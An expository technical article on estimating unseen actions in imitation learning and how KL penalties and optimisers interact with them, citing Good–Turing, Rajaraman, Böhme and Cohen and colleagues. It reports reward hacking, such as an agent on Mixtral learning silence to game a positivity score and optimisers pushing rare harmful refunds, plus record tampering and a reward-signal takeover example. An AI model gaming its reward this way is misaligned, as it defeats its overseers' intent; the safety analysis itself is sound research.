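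| Seconds recorded | Settings seen | M | Good–Turing | WingIt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 99.9% | 0.01% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99% | 0.01% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 950 | 90% | 0.009% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 6,300 | 37% | 0.004% | 37% |

WingIt's estimate is still too low with a 1,000-second window because some settings last longer than that, so seconds in those settings still have matches outside the window, at the far end of the same stretch. In the worst case, no estimator can improve on WingIt's mean squared error by more than a logarithmic factor, because an earlier result that Pananjady and colleagues cite gives a lower limit proportional to T/N. WingIt also estimates the blind-spot mass, with an error bound that grows in proportion to the threshold.

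In simulations, the researchers let the number of states grow along with the record. For a chain that moved half the time, the error shrank as the record grew with a window of 8, but not with windows of 1 or 4. Chains that stayed put more often needed longer windows. Among powers of two, the best window was 4 for a chain that stayed put 10 per cent of the time, 16 for 50 per cent and 64 for 90 per cent.

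A designer rarely knows T. The researchers suggest measuring what fraction of the last third of the record is absent from the first third, then trying windows of 1, 2, 4 and so on until WingIt's estimate from the first third roughly matches that fraction. This worked well in most of their simulations, but it needed long records when the chain was very sticky, and it is unproven. No method of this kind can detect changes slower than the record. For example, a one-hour record will usually be the same whether the operator changes the setting once a year or never.

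Dependence isn't always so harmful. Pananjady and colleagues also tried *A Tale of Two Cities*, which has 136,092 words once some names are merged, and treated the word frequencies in the whole novel as the true probabilities. M fell from about 45 per cent for passages of 600 words to about 10 per cent for passages of 19,200. Every window they tried had a similar error, although the words of a novel are far from independent. Writers don't usually repeat a word a hundred times in a row, the way the operator repeats a setting.

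### A demonstrator who changes afterwards

All of these estimates describe the demonstrator who produced the record. Suppose the demonstrator's distribution was p at that time and is p′ now, with a total variation of d between them. The record fixes the set U of unseen actions, and no event can change its probability by more than d. The new missing mass M′ = p′(U) therefore satisfies

M − d ≤ M′ ≤ M + d.

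For example, the clerk's firm had no vouchers when the record was made, so "we can offer you a voucher" was an excluded action. The firm introduces vouchers in October, and the clerk now offers one in 5 per cent of replies and uses all other replies proportionally less, so d is 0.05. If M was 3 per cent, M′ is 0.95 × 3 + 5, or about 7.9 per cent, just under the limit of 8 per cent.

A perfect copy of the old clerk still has a Q of 3 per cent and never offers a voucher, so its KL divergence from the new clerk is infinite. An imitator that spread its 3 per cent evenly over the 120 unseen replies, including vouchers, would do better. The change of clerk would add about 0.22 nats to its KL divergence, still many times the earlier requirement of 0.01 nats.

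A designer can't estimate d from the old record. Two firms could have clerks who behave identically until the record ends, after which one clerk carries on as before and the other switches entirely to new replies. Both firms are equally likely to produce any given record, so no estimator can tell them apart, however long the record is, even though d is 0 for the first firm and 1 for the second. To limit M′, the designer needs a limit on d from outside the record, for example from knowing that the firm's rules haven't changed.

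New demonstrations can reveal a change that has already happened. If the clerk now offers vouchers in 5 per cent of replies, the rule of three implies that about 60 new replies give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. For a new action that the clerk takes one time in 1,000, the same chance requires about 3,000 replies.

The imitator can also drift if its developers keep retraining it on its own output. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses a loop in which a model generates candidates, a checker accepts some of them, and the accepted ones shape the next version of the model. Applied to one batch of outputs, Good–Turing estimates how much of the current version's behaviour is absent from that batch, not the chance of a valid output that no earlier round had found. If every output in the batch appears only once, the estimate is 100 per cent, even if earlier rounds had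 already produced all of them.

Avestimehr and colleagues also give a simplified model of how such a loop narrows. In each round, the odds of an accepted output against one not yet found grow by a factor of e^η, where η is the strength of the feedback. With η = 0.5, twenty rounds multiply the odds by about 22,000. Pulling each new version back towards a fixed original distribution, with strength λ, limits the total growth to a factor of e^(η/λ), which is about 7 when λ = 0.25. The pull can't give probability to an action that had none in the original distribution.

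### An imitator that leaves the demonstrator's path

Even if the demonstrator never changes, the imitator's own actions may lead it to states that the demonstrator didn't visit. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) calculated how much reward the imitator can lose this way. In their setting, a task has S states and lasts H steps, each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the record contains N complete episodes. The demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state at the same step.

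Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator exactly wherever the record shows what to do. The imitator therefore visits the same states as the demonstrator would until its first mistake, which can happen only in a state that no recorded episode reached at that step. The probability of such a state is a missing mass of states rather than of actions. The earlier argument for the bound K/(eN) therefore gives a bound of S/(eN) here, and Rajaraman and colleagues use the slightly looser 4S/(9N).

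The rest of the bound comes from two factors of H. The imitator has H chances per episode to reach such a state, so the probability of at least one mistake is at most H × 4S/(9N). After a mistake it may earn nothing more, which costs up to H. The average loss of reward is therefore at most

(4/9) · S · H²/N.

With 50 states, 20 steps and 10,000 episodes, the loss is at most 0.9 out of a possible 20. Doubling the steps to 40 raises the bound to 3.6 out of a possible 40.

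The researchers prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on the H² by more than a constant factor. Their example has one common state, many rare ones and a failure state. Each time the imitator takes the demonstrator's action, it receives a reward of 1 and moves to a random state, usually the common one. Any other action leads to the failure state, where it stays and receives no reward. Each rare state has a probability of 1/(N + 1), so the chance that the record doesn't contain it at a given step is about 37 per cent.

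With 50 rare states, 1,000 recorded episodes and so many actions that a guess is almost always wrong, the figures are:

| Steps per episode | Demonstrator's steps in unrecorded states | Imitator's steps in unrecorded states | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8% | 17% | 3.4 of 20 |
| 40 | 1.8% | 30% | 12 of 40 |
| 80 | 1.8% | 48% | 39 of 80 |

The demonstrator returns from an unrecorded state to a recorded one after one step, but the imitator never returns. Every action in an unrecorded state is unseen, so M and Q both average 1.8 per cent over the demonstrator's own steps. Over the steps the imitator takes in 80-step episodes, Q averages 48 per cent. A designer who measures Q only in states from held-out demonstrations would miss this difference.

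The popular remedy of letting the imitator ask the demonstrator for help while it practises doesn't improve the worst case. In that case, any departure from the demonstrator's advice puts the imitator in the failure state, where there is nothing left to learn. In many real tasks, the imitator can recover from mistakes, so demonstrations of how to recover are useful. For example, a robot that drops a cup can often pick it up again.

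For a demonstrator whose action in a given state can vary, the bound has an extra factor of log N. The proof compares two policies, the second of which is imaginary because it needs access to the demonstrator. In each state, both take the action from the first recorded episode that visited it. If no episode did, the first policy picks an action at random and the second samples one from the demonstrator. Averaged over possible sets of recorded episodes, the first policy earns exactly as much as the count-based clone, and the second earns exactly as much as the demonstrator. The two policies differ only in episodes that reach an unrecorded state, so the proof only has to bound the probability of those episodes.

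A designer who knows exactly how the environment responds to each action, for example from a good simulator, can do better. Rajaraman and colleagues copy the demonstrator in states that appear in one half of the record. In all other states, they choose actions that make the imitator visit each combination of state and action about as often as the demonstrator did in the other half. For a consistent demonstrator, this reduces H² to H^(3/2), or from 400 to 89 in a 20-step task.

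One of the two factors of H comes partly from the units, since a longer episode has more reward to lose. The other depends on each step having its own policy, so that a demonstration at step 3 gives no information about step 4. Foster and colleagues later showed that the dependence on H can disappear for cloning with the log loss if the total reward per episode is bounded and the policy class doesn't grow more complex with the number of steps.

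### Collecting demonstrations where something new is likely

People who collect demonstrations may also choose where to look next based on what they have found so far. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2018) studies this problem for power grids. Engineers have to find the dangerous failures among more than 100,000 possible ones, with only minutes to simulate them. Several rough models each generate candidate failures at random, and the engineers must decide which model to draw from next.

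Their method, Good-UCB, gives each source i a score,

Fᵢ/nᵢ + C √(ln(4t)/nᵢ).

Fᵢ is the number of dangerous failures that source i has suggested exactly once and no other source has suggested, nᵢ is the number of requests made to source i, t is the current round, and C is a constant that the engineers choose. The first term is a Good–Turing estimate for source i alone. The second is an uncertainty bonus that raises the score of sources that have had few requests. Each request goes to the source with the highest score.

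Good–Turing still works for each source because a source's draws remain i.i.d. however the engineers choose between sources. It doesn't work for the pooled record. Suppose a designer keeps going back to the clerk who produces the most new replies:

| | Replies recorded | Singletons | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk 1 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Clerk 2 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Clerk 3 | 800 | 96 | 12% |
| Pooled record | 1,000 | 99 | 9.9% |

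If the clerks will share future requests equally, and none of them uses another's replies, the right estimate is the average of the three clerks' figures, 5 per cent. The pooled figure is almost twice as high because clerk 3 supplied most of the record.

Choosing as you go also affects the margin of error, because the number of draws from a source then depends on the results. A designer who stops as soon as the estimate looks low will tend to stop when it is low by chance. Bubeck and colleagues guard against this with an interval that holds at many record lengths at once. For a single clerk, the 95 per cent margin at 1,000 replies would grow from ±0.16 to ±0.26 if it had to hold at every length up to 1,000.

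The proof for Good-UCB assumes that no two sources suggest the same dangerous failure, although the method also did well in experiments where they did. The proof bounds how many fewer failures Good-UCB finds than an ideal strategy that knows each source's remaining missing mass. With three sources, this bound exceeds the total number of requests until about 16,000 have been made. Bubeck and colleagues also point out that a bound of this form describes long runs badly, because it keeps growing while the actual gap closes as any reasonable strategy eventually finds everything.

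The situation is worse when the search changes the source. Fuzzing tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. A blackbox fuzzer ignores what happens inside the program, so its inputs can be i.i.d. A greybox fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and makes variations of it. Suppose a crash requires three particular characters in a row, each with 256 possibilities. A random input has a one in 17 million chance of causing it. Once the fuzzer has kept an input with the right first character and varies only the rest, the chance rises to one in 65,000, and with two characters right it is one in 256.

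In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the remaining risk in greybox fuzzing. An engineer who trusts these estimators may stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. Böhme and colleagues propose new estimators that allow for the bias. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues report that the same feedback also prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program's code a fuzzer can ever reach.

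Estimates in fuzzing can also be too high. Good–Turing for parts, the version that estimated the number of new paragraphs in the clerk's next letter, is commonly used to estimate how many new pieces of code the next input will reach. But one input often reaches several new pieces at once, since running a function also runs everything it calls. If one input in 1,000 reaches something new and each such input reaches 50 new pieces, the expected number of new pieces is 0.05. Using that number as the chance of any discovery overestimates the chance by a factor of 50. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) treats this overestimate as a reason testers waste effort on campaigns that have little left to find.

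Imitation learning has a problem similar to the greybox one. A designer may let the imitator act, look for situations where it struggles and ask the demonstrator what to do there. Each round then changes which situations appear in the next. Singletons from earlier rounds don't show how much will be new under the final policy, so the designer needs some demonstrations from situations that the final policy reaches.

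### Tampered records

An attacker who can alter the record needs very few changes to distort the Good–Turing estimate. Replacing one demonstration changes the number of singletons by at most two, so it moves the estimate by at most 2/N. The attacker lowers the estimate fastest by overwriting one singleton with a copy of another, which removes the first from the record and makes the second occur twice. The clerk's record has 30 singletons, so 15 changes, or 1.5 per cent of the record, bring the estimate from 3 per cent to zero.

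Meanwhile the true M rises, because the 15 overwritten replies are now unseen too. The 30 singletons together had an estimated probability of 2 per cent, so losing half of them raises M from about 3 to about 4 per cent.

An attacker could also raise the estimate, perhaps so that the designer leaves more probability on unseen replies. If a reply occurs twice and the attacker changes one copy into something new, both become singletons. The clerk's record has ten such replies, so ten changes would raise the estimate from 3 to 5 per cent. After that, each change to a common reply adds only one singleton.

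If the designer knows that at most m of the N demonstrations were altered, they can recover the original estimate from the altered record to within 2m/N, which is 3 percentage points for 15 changes in 1,000. But the imitator learns from the altered record, and M is different for that record.

The most direct attack doesn't show up in M or Q. If an attacker changes five ordinary replies into offers to refund ten times the payment, the record contains five instances of an offer the clerk would never make, so the offer is neither an unseen action nor a singleton. The count-based clone makes the offer 0.5 per cent of the time, and its Q is still zero.

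A small set of trustworthy new demonstrations protects against the false estimates, but not against the false refunds. The designer can test the record against the new replies, as with the two halves of the clerk's replies earlier, and the margin of error doesn't depend on how the record was produced. If 12 of 300 new replies are absent from the record, M is about 4 per cent, and at most about 6.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The test also works if the record is strongly dependent or predates a change of rules, as long as the new replies are i.i.d. draws from the clerk's present behaviour. Someone has to compare the recorded replies with the firm's rules to find the false refunds.

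### A guarantee for every sequence

Some methods have guarantees that assume nothing about where the data came from. In *Always Good Turing* (2003), Alon Orlitsky, Narayana Santhanam and Junan Zhang judge an estimator by how well it predicts a whole sequence, one action at a time. At each step, the estimator gives a probability to every action seen so far and one to "something new", without having to name the new action. Its probability for the sequence is the product of the probabilities it gave to what happened at each step.

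For each sequence of actions, the paper divides the highest probability that any fixed distribution, with independent draws, would have given the sequence by the probability the estimator gave it. The estimator's attenuation is this ratio, averaged per action as a geometric mean, in the worst case over all long sequences. An attenuation of 1 means that no fixed distribution, even one chosen with hindsight, predicts a long sequence appreciably better per action than the estimator does. Some common estimators have infinite attenuation. Good–Turing's is low but above 1, and the paper constructs a new estimator that achieves exactly 1.

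Some of the proofs use results by Hardy and Ramanujan on partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum. Their role is easiest to see when the sequence's length is known in advance. In "abracadabra", one letter occurs five times, two occur twice and two occur once, and 5 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 is one of the 56 partitions of 11. There are 20,790 patterns of new and repeated letters with these counts. Under any fixed distribution, all are equally likely, so none has a probability above 1/20,790.

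A method that divides its probability equally among the 56 partitions, and then equally among the patterns for each, gives this pattern a probability of 1/(56 × 20,790). No fixed distribution can give a pattern more than 56 times the probability this method does. For 1,000 actions the factor is 2.4 × 10³¹, or 1.075 per action, and for a million actions it is 1.003 per action. The number of partitions grows slowly enough that the factor per action approaches 1 as the number of actions increases.

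The guarantee covers every sequence, including one that an adversary picks, but it doesn't limit the probability that the adversary will do something new next. An adversary doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, so there may be no M to estimate. The guarantee also applies only to the average log loss over the whole sequence. Suppose a machine operator has let the machine run 1,000 times, and the estimator gives "something new" a probability of one in 1,000. If the operator then opens the guard, the log loss on that step is 6.9 nats, which adds only 0.007 nats to the average.

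An adversary who can see the estimates can defeat them at every step by taking a new action whenever the estimator gives that a probability below one half and repeating an old one otherwise. The estimator then never gives more than one half to what happens. This is consistent with an attenuation of 1, which here implies that no fixed distribution could have predicted the sequence much better than coin tosses. Predicting nearly as well as the best fixed distribution therefore guarantees little accuracy.

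Guarantees that compare an estimator with better-informed estimators can be more useful when the data come from one distribution. *Competitive Distribution Estimation* (Orlitsky and Suresh, 2015) proves such a guarantee for every discrete distribution. This supports using Good–Turing-style methods for an ordinary clerk, but only if the clerk's actions come from a single distribution.

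## What happens when an optimiser seeks out the unseen actions?

An imitator can give an excluded action a probability of one in a million and still take it. Over ten million independent decisions, the action will occur ten times on average. The chance that it occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁷), or 99.995 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance that it never occurs in those decisions, its probability would have to be below about one in a billion. By the rule of three, confirming this by sampling would take about three billion decisions without a single occurrence.

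Those ten occurrences would come at random. An optimiser, a procedure that searches for the behaviour with the highest score, can make them far more common. The simplest kind samples many replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the clerk's imitator offers an excessive refund one time in 10,000, and the firm's scoring system wrongly rates that offer above every other reply. If the firm samples 1,000 replies to each request and sends the highest-scoring one, about 9.5 per cent of customers will get the excessive refund.

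### The price of a rare action

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and it usually starts from an imitator. Designers often subtract a penalty to keep the result close to the starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective for language models trained on human preferences:

expected reward − β KL(π‖q),

where π is the optimised policy, q is the imitator and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy may exploit errors in the learned reward.

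The optimised policy π comes first in this KL divergence, so the penalty is infinite if π takes an action that has zero probability under q. The penalty for any other action is finite, although *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a language model's probability for a whole text can be astronomically small.

If the optimiser raises an action's probability from q to r and scales down all the others equally, the KL divergence is

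r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − q)].

Making the action certain (r = 1) costs ln(1/q).

| Raised to | Cost from one in 10,000 | Cost from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 nats | 0.08 nats |
| 10% | 0.6 nats | 1.1 nats |
| 50% | 3.9 nats | 6.2 nats |
| 100% | 9.2 nats | 13.8 nats |

Making an action certain takes only 4.6 more nats if the action is a hundred times rarer. Reducing Q therefore protects much better against random occurrences than against an optimiser.

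The strength of the penalty, β, matters more. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each action's probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the excessive refund starts with a probability of one in 10,000 and its reward is 1 point higher than that of every other reply. The optimised policy offers it 1.5 per cent of the time with β = 0.2, 69 per cent with β = 0.1 and 99.998 per cent with β = 0.05. The designer needs to know how wrong the reward can be before choosing β.

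If the imitator gives a particular long letter a probability of e^(−200), a policy that always writes that exact letter has a KL divergence of 200 nats from the imitator. But an optimiser seldom needs one exact letter. It may need only a habit, such as writing as little as possible. Once the habit has appeared a few times in a conversation, the imitator may itself predict more of the same, so continuing the habit adds little to the divergence.

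### Close to the copy, far from the original

The designer wants the optimised policy π to stay close to the demonstrator p, but can only calculate its KL divergence from the imitator q. Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule by which two towns that are each within a kilometre of a third are within two kilometres of each other. Keeping π close to q therefore doesn't guarantee that π is close to p, even when q is.

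If the imitator (q) offers an excessive refund 1 per cent of the time and the clerk (p) never does, KL(p‖q) is only about 0.01. An optimised policy (π) identical to the imitator has a KL(π‖q) of zero but an infinite KL(π‖p). An optimiser can raise the probability of an excessive refund to about 36 per cent while the penalty, KL(π‖q), is only 1 nat.

Cohen and colleagues show that total variation makes a worse constraint than KL divergence, even though it satisfies the rule for towns. Suppose the imitator is a perfect copy of the clerk and the optimised policy must stay within a total variation of 0.01 from it. The optimiser can move one percentage point of probability to the reply with the highest reward, even if the clerk never gives that reply. They prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise expected reward gain probability, and these are the actions to worry about if the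 reward is wrong. A finite KL divergence from a perfect copy would have kept the probability of a reply the clerk never gives at zero.

### Programs that switch

Cohen and colleagues argue that in a new situation even an ideal Bayesian imitator can't learn to give excluded actions almost no probability. Their imitator considers every computer program that could predict the demonstrator's actions. Before seeing any data, it gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then adjusts the weights by how well each program predicts the record. This method, called Solomonoff induction, formalises the preference for simple explanations.

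Let E be an event that happens for the first time at time t, and let U be the function that scores the agent's whole history between 0 and 1. Take any target v below the best expected score available, where the imitator's own model of the world supplies the expectation. The theorem states that some policy π has an expected score above v and, from time t on,

KL(π‖q) ≤ ln 2 × [K(U) + K(E) + K(v·q(h)) + d] nats.

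(The published statement divides by log 2, which gives a looser limit than its proof supports.) K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The four terms are:

- K(U), the length of the scoring rule. If the score simply adds up rewards, this is very short.
- K(E), the length of a program that recognises the event. "The first request in a new year" is short, while a long list of coincidences is not.
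- K(v·q(h)), the length of the target multiplied by the probability that the Bayesian model gave to the history h so far. The policy search in the proof needs this number to know when to stop.
- d, a fixed allowance for the code that does the searching and switching.

The third term is the hardest to interpret, but it needn't be large even when the history is very long. The target v is adjustable, so we can round the product down to a number that takes few bits to write. If the history had a probability of around 2^(−1,000,000), the exponent would take about 20 bits, plus a few to mark where it ends. Seven more bits for the leading digits would keep v within 2 per cent of the best score.

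The proof takes each program that might describe the demonstrator and builds a second version. This version makes the same predictions until E happens, then searches for a policy that scores above v and predicts that the demonstrator will follow that policy. The extra code takes at most Δ bits, where Δ is the sum of the four terms, so the second version's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

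Until E happens, both versions assign identical probabilities to everything in the record, so the data cannot change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, the switching programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, so the imitator assigns any course of action at least that fraction of the probability the switching policy assigns it. The KL divergence from the switching policy to the imitator is therefore at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

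If Δ were 30 bits, the switching programs would hold about a billionth of the weight. Nobody would notice them by sampling from the imitator, but an optimiser with a budget of 21 nats could follow them for as long as it operates. It could also copy the imitator until E occurs, which would leave the whole budget available at that moment. The limit does not depend on what the demonstrator would have done, so imitating a clerk who would never exploit the firm's payment system gives no protection if no earlier request arrived under the same novel condition.

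The theorem is weaker for small budgets. A program of 1,000 bits is only about 125 characters of text, yet it would put the limit at 693 nats. Cohen and colleagues don't calculate Δ for any real system. But the limit covers an agent's entire lifetime, so a seemingly strict allowance of 0.001 nats per action adds up to 1,000 nats over a million actions.

The result also proves only that such a policy exists and doesn't establish that training would find it. Its relevance to safety depends on assuming that a nearly perfect score is itself a bad sign. Cohen and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of an agent that could permanently secure maximum reward only by taking control of the reward signal.

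### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the theorem. A longer record helps only because some events that would have been new have already happened, so the next new event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the record gets longer, the number of bits needed to describe the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

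More data raises the limit on the KL divergence only slightly. After a million steps, step 2²⁰ (1,048,576) has yet to occur. A program that recognises this step needs a fixed amount of code plus the exponent, 20, which takes five bits to store. After a trillion steps, step 2⁴⁰ has yet to occur, and its exponent takes six bits. A million times as much data therefore adds roughly one bit to the program and about 0.7 nats to the limit.

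A sensible designer would give very little weight to the hypothesis that a real clerk changes character at step 1,048,576. Solomonoff induction also gives it little weight, but even a little is enough for the optimiser. As a more practical comparison, Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions even though their datasets are enormous.

### The silent teacher

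To look for the same effect in a real network, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had learned only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

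The researchers first tried a constant penalty per token. The agent either found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty or, when the penalty was stronger, failed to learn at all. They therefore built a policy that couldn't exceed a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, and gradually raised the budget to that level during training.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher's turn was empty, the student's reply tended to be empty too, and the classifier scored it as neutral, at 0.5. Empty turns also use few tokens, so more of them fit into a conversation and the rewards add up. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself assigned silence a high probability, so staying silent used little more. The agent used some of the remaining budget to switch from double to single line spacing,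 which made room for more turns. With 10 nats, it didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or ensure empty replies, but it used almost all of what it had to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations. Each cell gives the shares of comparisons that the first and second policies won, with 95 per cent margins of error.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
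|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% (±3.6) | 4.0% to 96.0% (±2.2) |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% (±4.1) | 29.0% to 71.0% (±5.1) |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% (±4.3) | 14.3% to 85.7% (±4.0) |

These figures come from agents that had learned to get a high reward. The researchers trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less than the others. The table therefore doesn't show how reliably optimisation works at 10 nats.

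The team then doubled the length of conversations without changing the total KL budget. This halved the average KL divergence per token, but silence's share of the teacher's turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, since more of each conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

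A policy within 10 nats of Mixtral can make a behaviour certain only if Mixtral gives it a probability of at least about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student. They infer that the agent was farther from human teachers than from Mixtral. But they didn't measure how often silence occurs in Mixtral's training data. That data may include broken transcripts, in which case silence could be rare among the demonstrators but not absent.

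They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the theory's claim that near-optimal policies are simple because a short program can search for them. Silence is simple too, but not because it gets the best score. They add that Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator, and that both the model and the training were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The experiment does support the narrower claim that an optimiser can steer a predictive model towards simple behaviour that its demonstrators would rarely, if ever, show.

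It could also explain a pattern that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured in 2023. They trained policies on a simplified reward and checked them against a "real" one. As the KL divergence from the starting policy grew, the real reward first rose, then fell while the divergence was still moderate.

### What KL penalties are tied to now

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularised to a predictive base policy. By 2026, whether developers used this KL penalty depended on the kind of training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes the penalty as a key ingredient of learning from human feedback, but notes that some researchers want to drop it when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. They argue that dropping it lets the model explore more and saves memory.

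Developers have acted on this by weakening or removing the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that for mathematics a weak penalty or none can work best. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, sets the penalty coefficient β to zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then depends only on expected reward, so it doesn't penalise moving away from the original model. Q still affects which actions training can discover, because training starts from the imitator.

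Dropping the penalty causes problems that developers notice for other reasons. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles images and text learned a set of reasoning tasks faster without the penalty, but later declined while the penalised model kept improving. The penalised model also did better on general tests. A weak penalty can also fail. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty and found that the penalty delayed the collapse of their answers but didn't prevent it.

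Other methods keep the penalty but change its reference policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference policy during long training because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) regularly replaces it with the current policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains some models from scratch and penalises divergence from a recent snapshot, so the penalty stabilises training without involving an imitation-learned policy.

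If the reference policy is reset during training, the trained policy can drift far from the original imitator while staying close to each new reference. Suppose an excluded action starts at a probability of one in 10,000 and doubles in probability before each reset. After 13 doublings, the policy takes it 82 per cent of the time. No single doubling moves the policy more than 0.36 nats from the latest reference, but the policy ends up 7.1 nats from the original imitator. A designer who relies on the penalty to keep excluded actions rare should also keep a copy of the original imitator and measure the policy's distance from it.

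### Acting only where the plausible models agree

Even a strict penalty for departing from the original imitator inherits that imitator's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues (2024) recommend changing the imitator, using a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This design also weighs many models of the demonstrator, but instead of averaging them, it gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

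The imitator ranks the models by their current weight and treats a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

Suppose the clerk's imitator has three models with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The second model stays because its weight is above the required 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The third drops out because its weight is below the required 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

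| | Weight | Refund | Voucher | Waive all fees | Ask the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | – |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | – |
| Bayesian average | – | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.09 | – |
| Minimum over plausible models | – | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

The Bayesian average waives all fees 9 per cent of the time. The cautious imitator never does so on its own, because the leading model gives that reply zero probability. But the clerk chooses one time in five, so the fees can still be waived if the clerk would sometimes waive them. Truncation also gives some actions zero probability, but it doesn't hand any choices to the demonstrator, so it can't preserve the demonstrator's rare actions in this way.

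The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, so if the true demonstrator is among those models, the imitator's own probability for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. Adding a strange hypothesis, such as a program that switches to exploiting the payment system, can lower the imitator's probabilities but not raise them, whereas a Bayesian average that included the program would give the exploit some probability.

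In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues show that, for any budget b, a policy within b nats of these minimum probabilities is also within b nats of the demonstrator. An action the demonstrator never takes has a minimum probability of zero, so no finite budget allows the optimiser to give it any probability. They describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

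The guarantee does not rule out unwise actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes. If the clerk offers an unwise discount one time in 10,000, an optimiser can still make that discount certain if it is allowed a distance of 9.2 nats or a little more. The optimiser also needs some allowance whenever the minimum probabilities add up to less than 1. If they add up to only 0.8, any policy that must always act is at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, away from them at that step. When the models share no action, the distance is infinite, so the optimiser needs permission to stop and ask.

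### Choosing restaurants

The 2022 paper tests the imitator on a small simulated job. An employee of an expensive travel agency answers four yes-or-no questions about each of three clients, telling a restaurant team whether the client wants many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and an attractive setting for photographs. For each client and question, the employee says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are 12 such probabilities, so the imitator considers 3¹², or 531,441, possible employees.

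At each step, the first client has a 1/4 chance of asking for a restaurant, and each of the others has a 1/16 chance. If no client asks, there is nothing to do. A client quits once the recommendations make some other set of probabilities more than 100 times as likely as the right one. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits at the first recommended restaurant without one.

The researchers set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the simulation 20 times, for 32,768 steps each. The imitator asked the employee an average of 487 times (± 53), and no client quit. About 12,300 steps in each run involve a request, so the imitator handled roughly 96 per cent of requests alone.

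In one run, after 1,000 steps, the plausible models gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 for assigning the second client a restaurant with a Michelin star and a photogenic setting but neither of the other two features. The leading model gave 0.22. The imitator chose that combination on its own with a probability of 0.11 and left more of the decision to the employee.

The example shows that the imitator can learn from a modest number of questions in a favourable case. Here, the 531,441 models included the correct employee by construction, and the imitator knew that the preferences never changed.

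### Guarantees without i.i.d. data

Earlier guarantees in imitation learning assumed that the task restarts, so that the imitator learns from many separate episodes. Cohen and colleagues (2022) assume no restarts, and the demonstrations need not be i.i.d. The environment and the demonstrator may both depend on everything that has happened so far. But the theory does require the demonstrator's true policy to be one of the models, with a starting weight w above zero.

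Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t, and A the number of possible actions. The first theorem limits the expected sum of the cubes:

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ A α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

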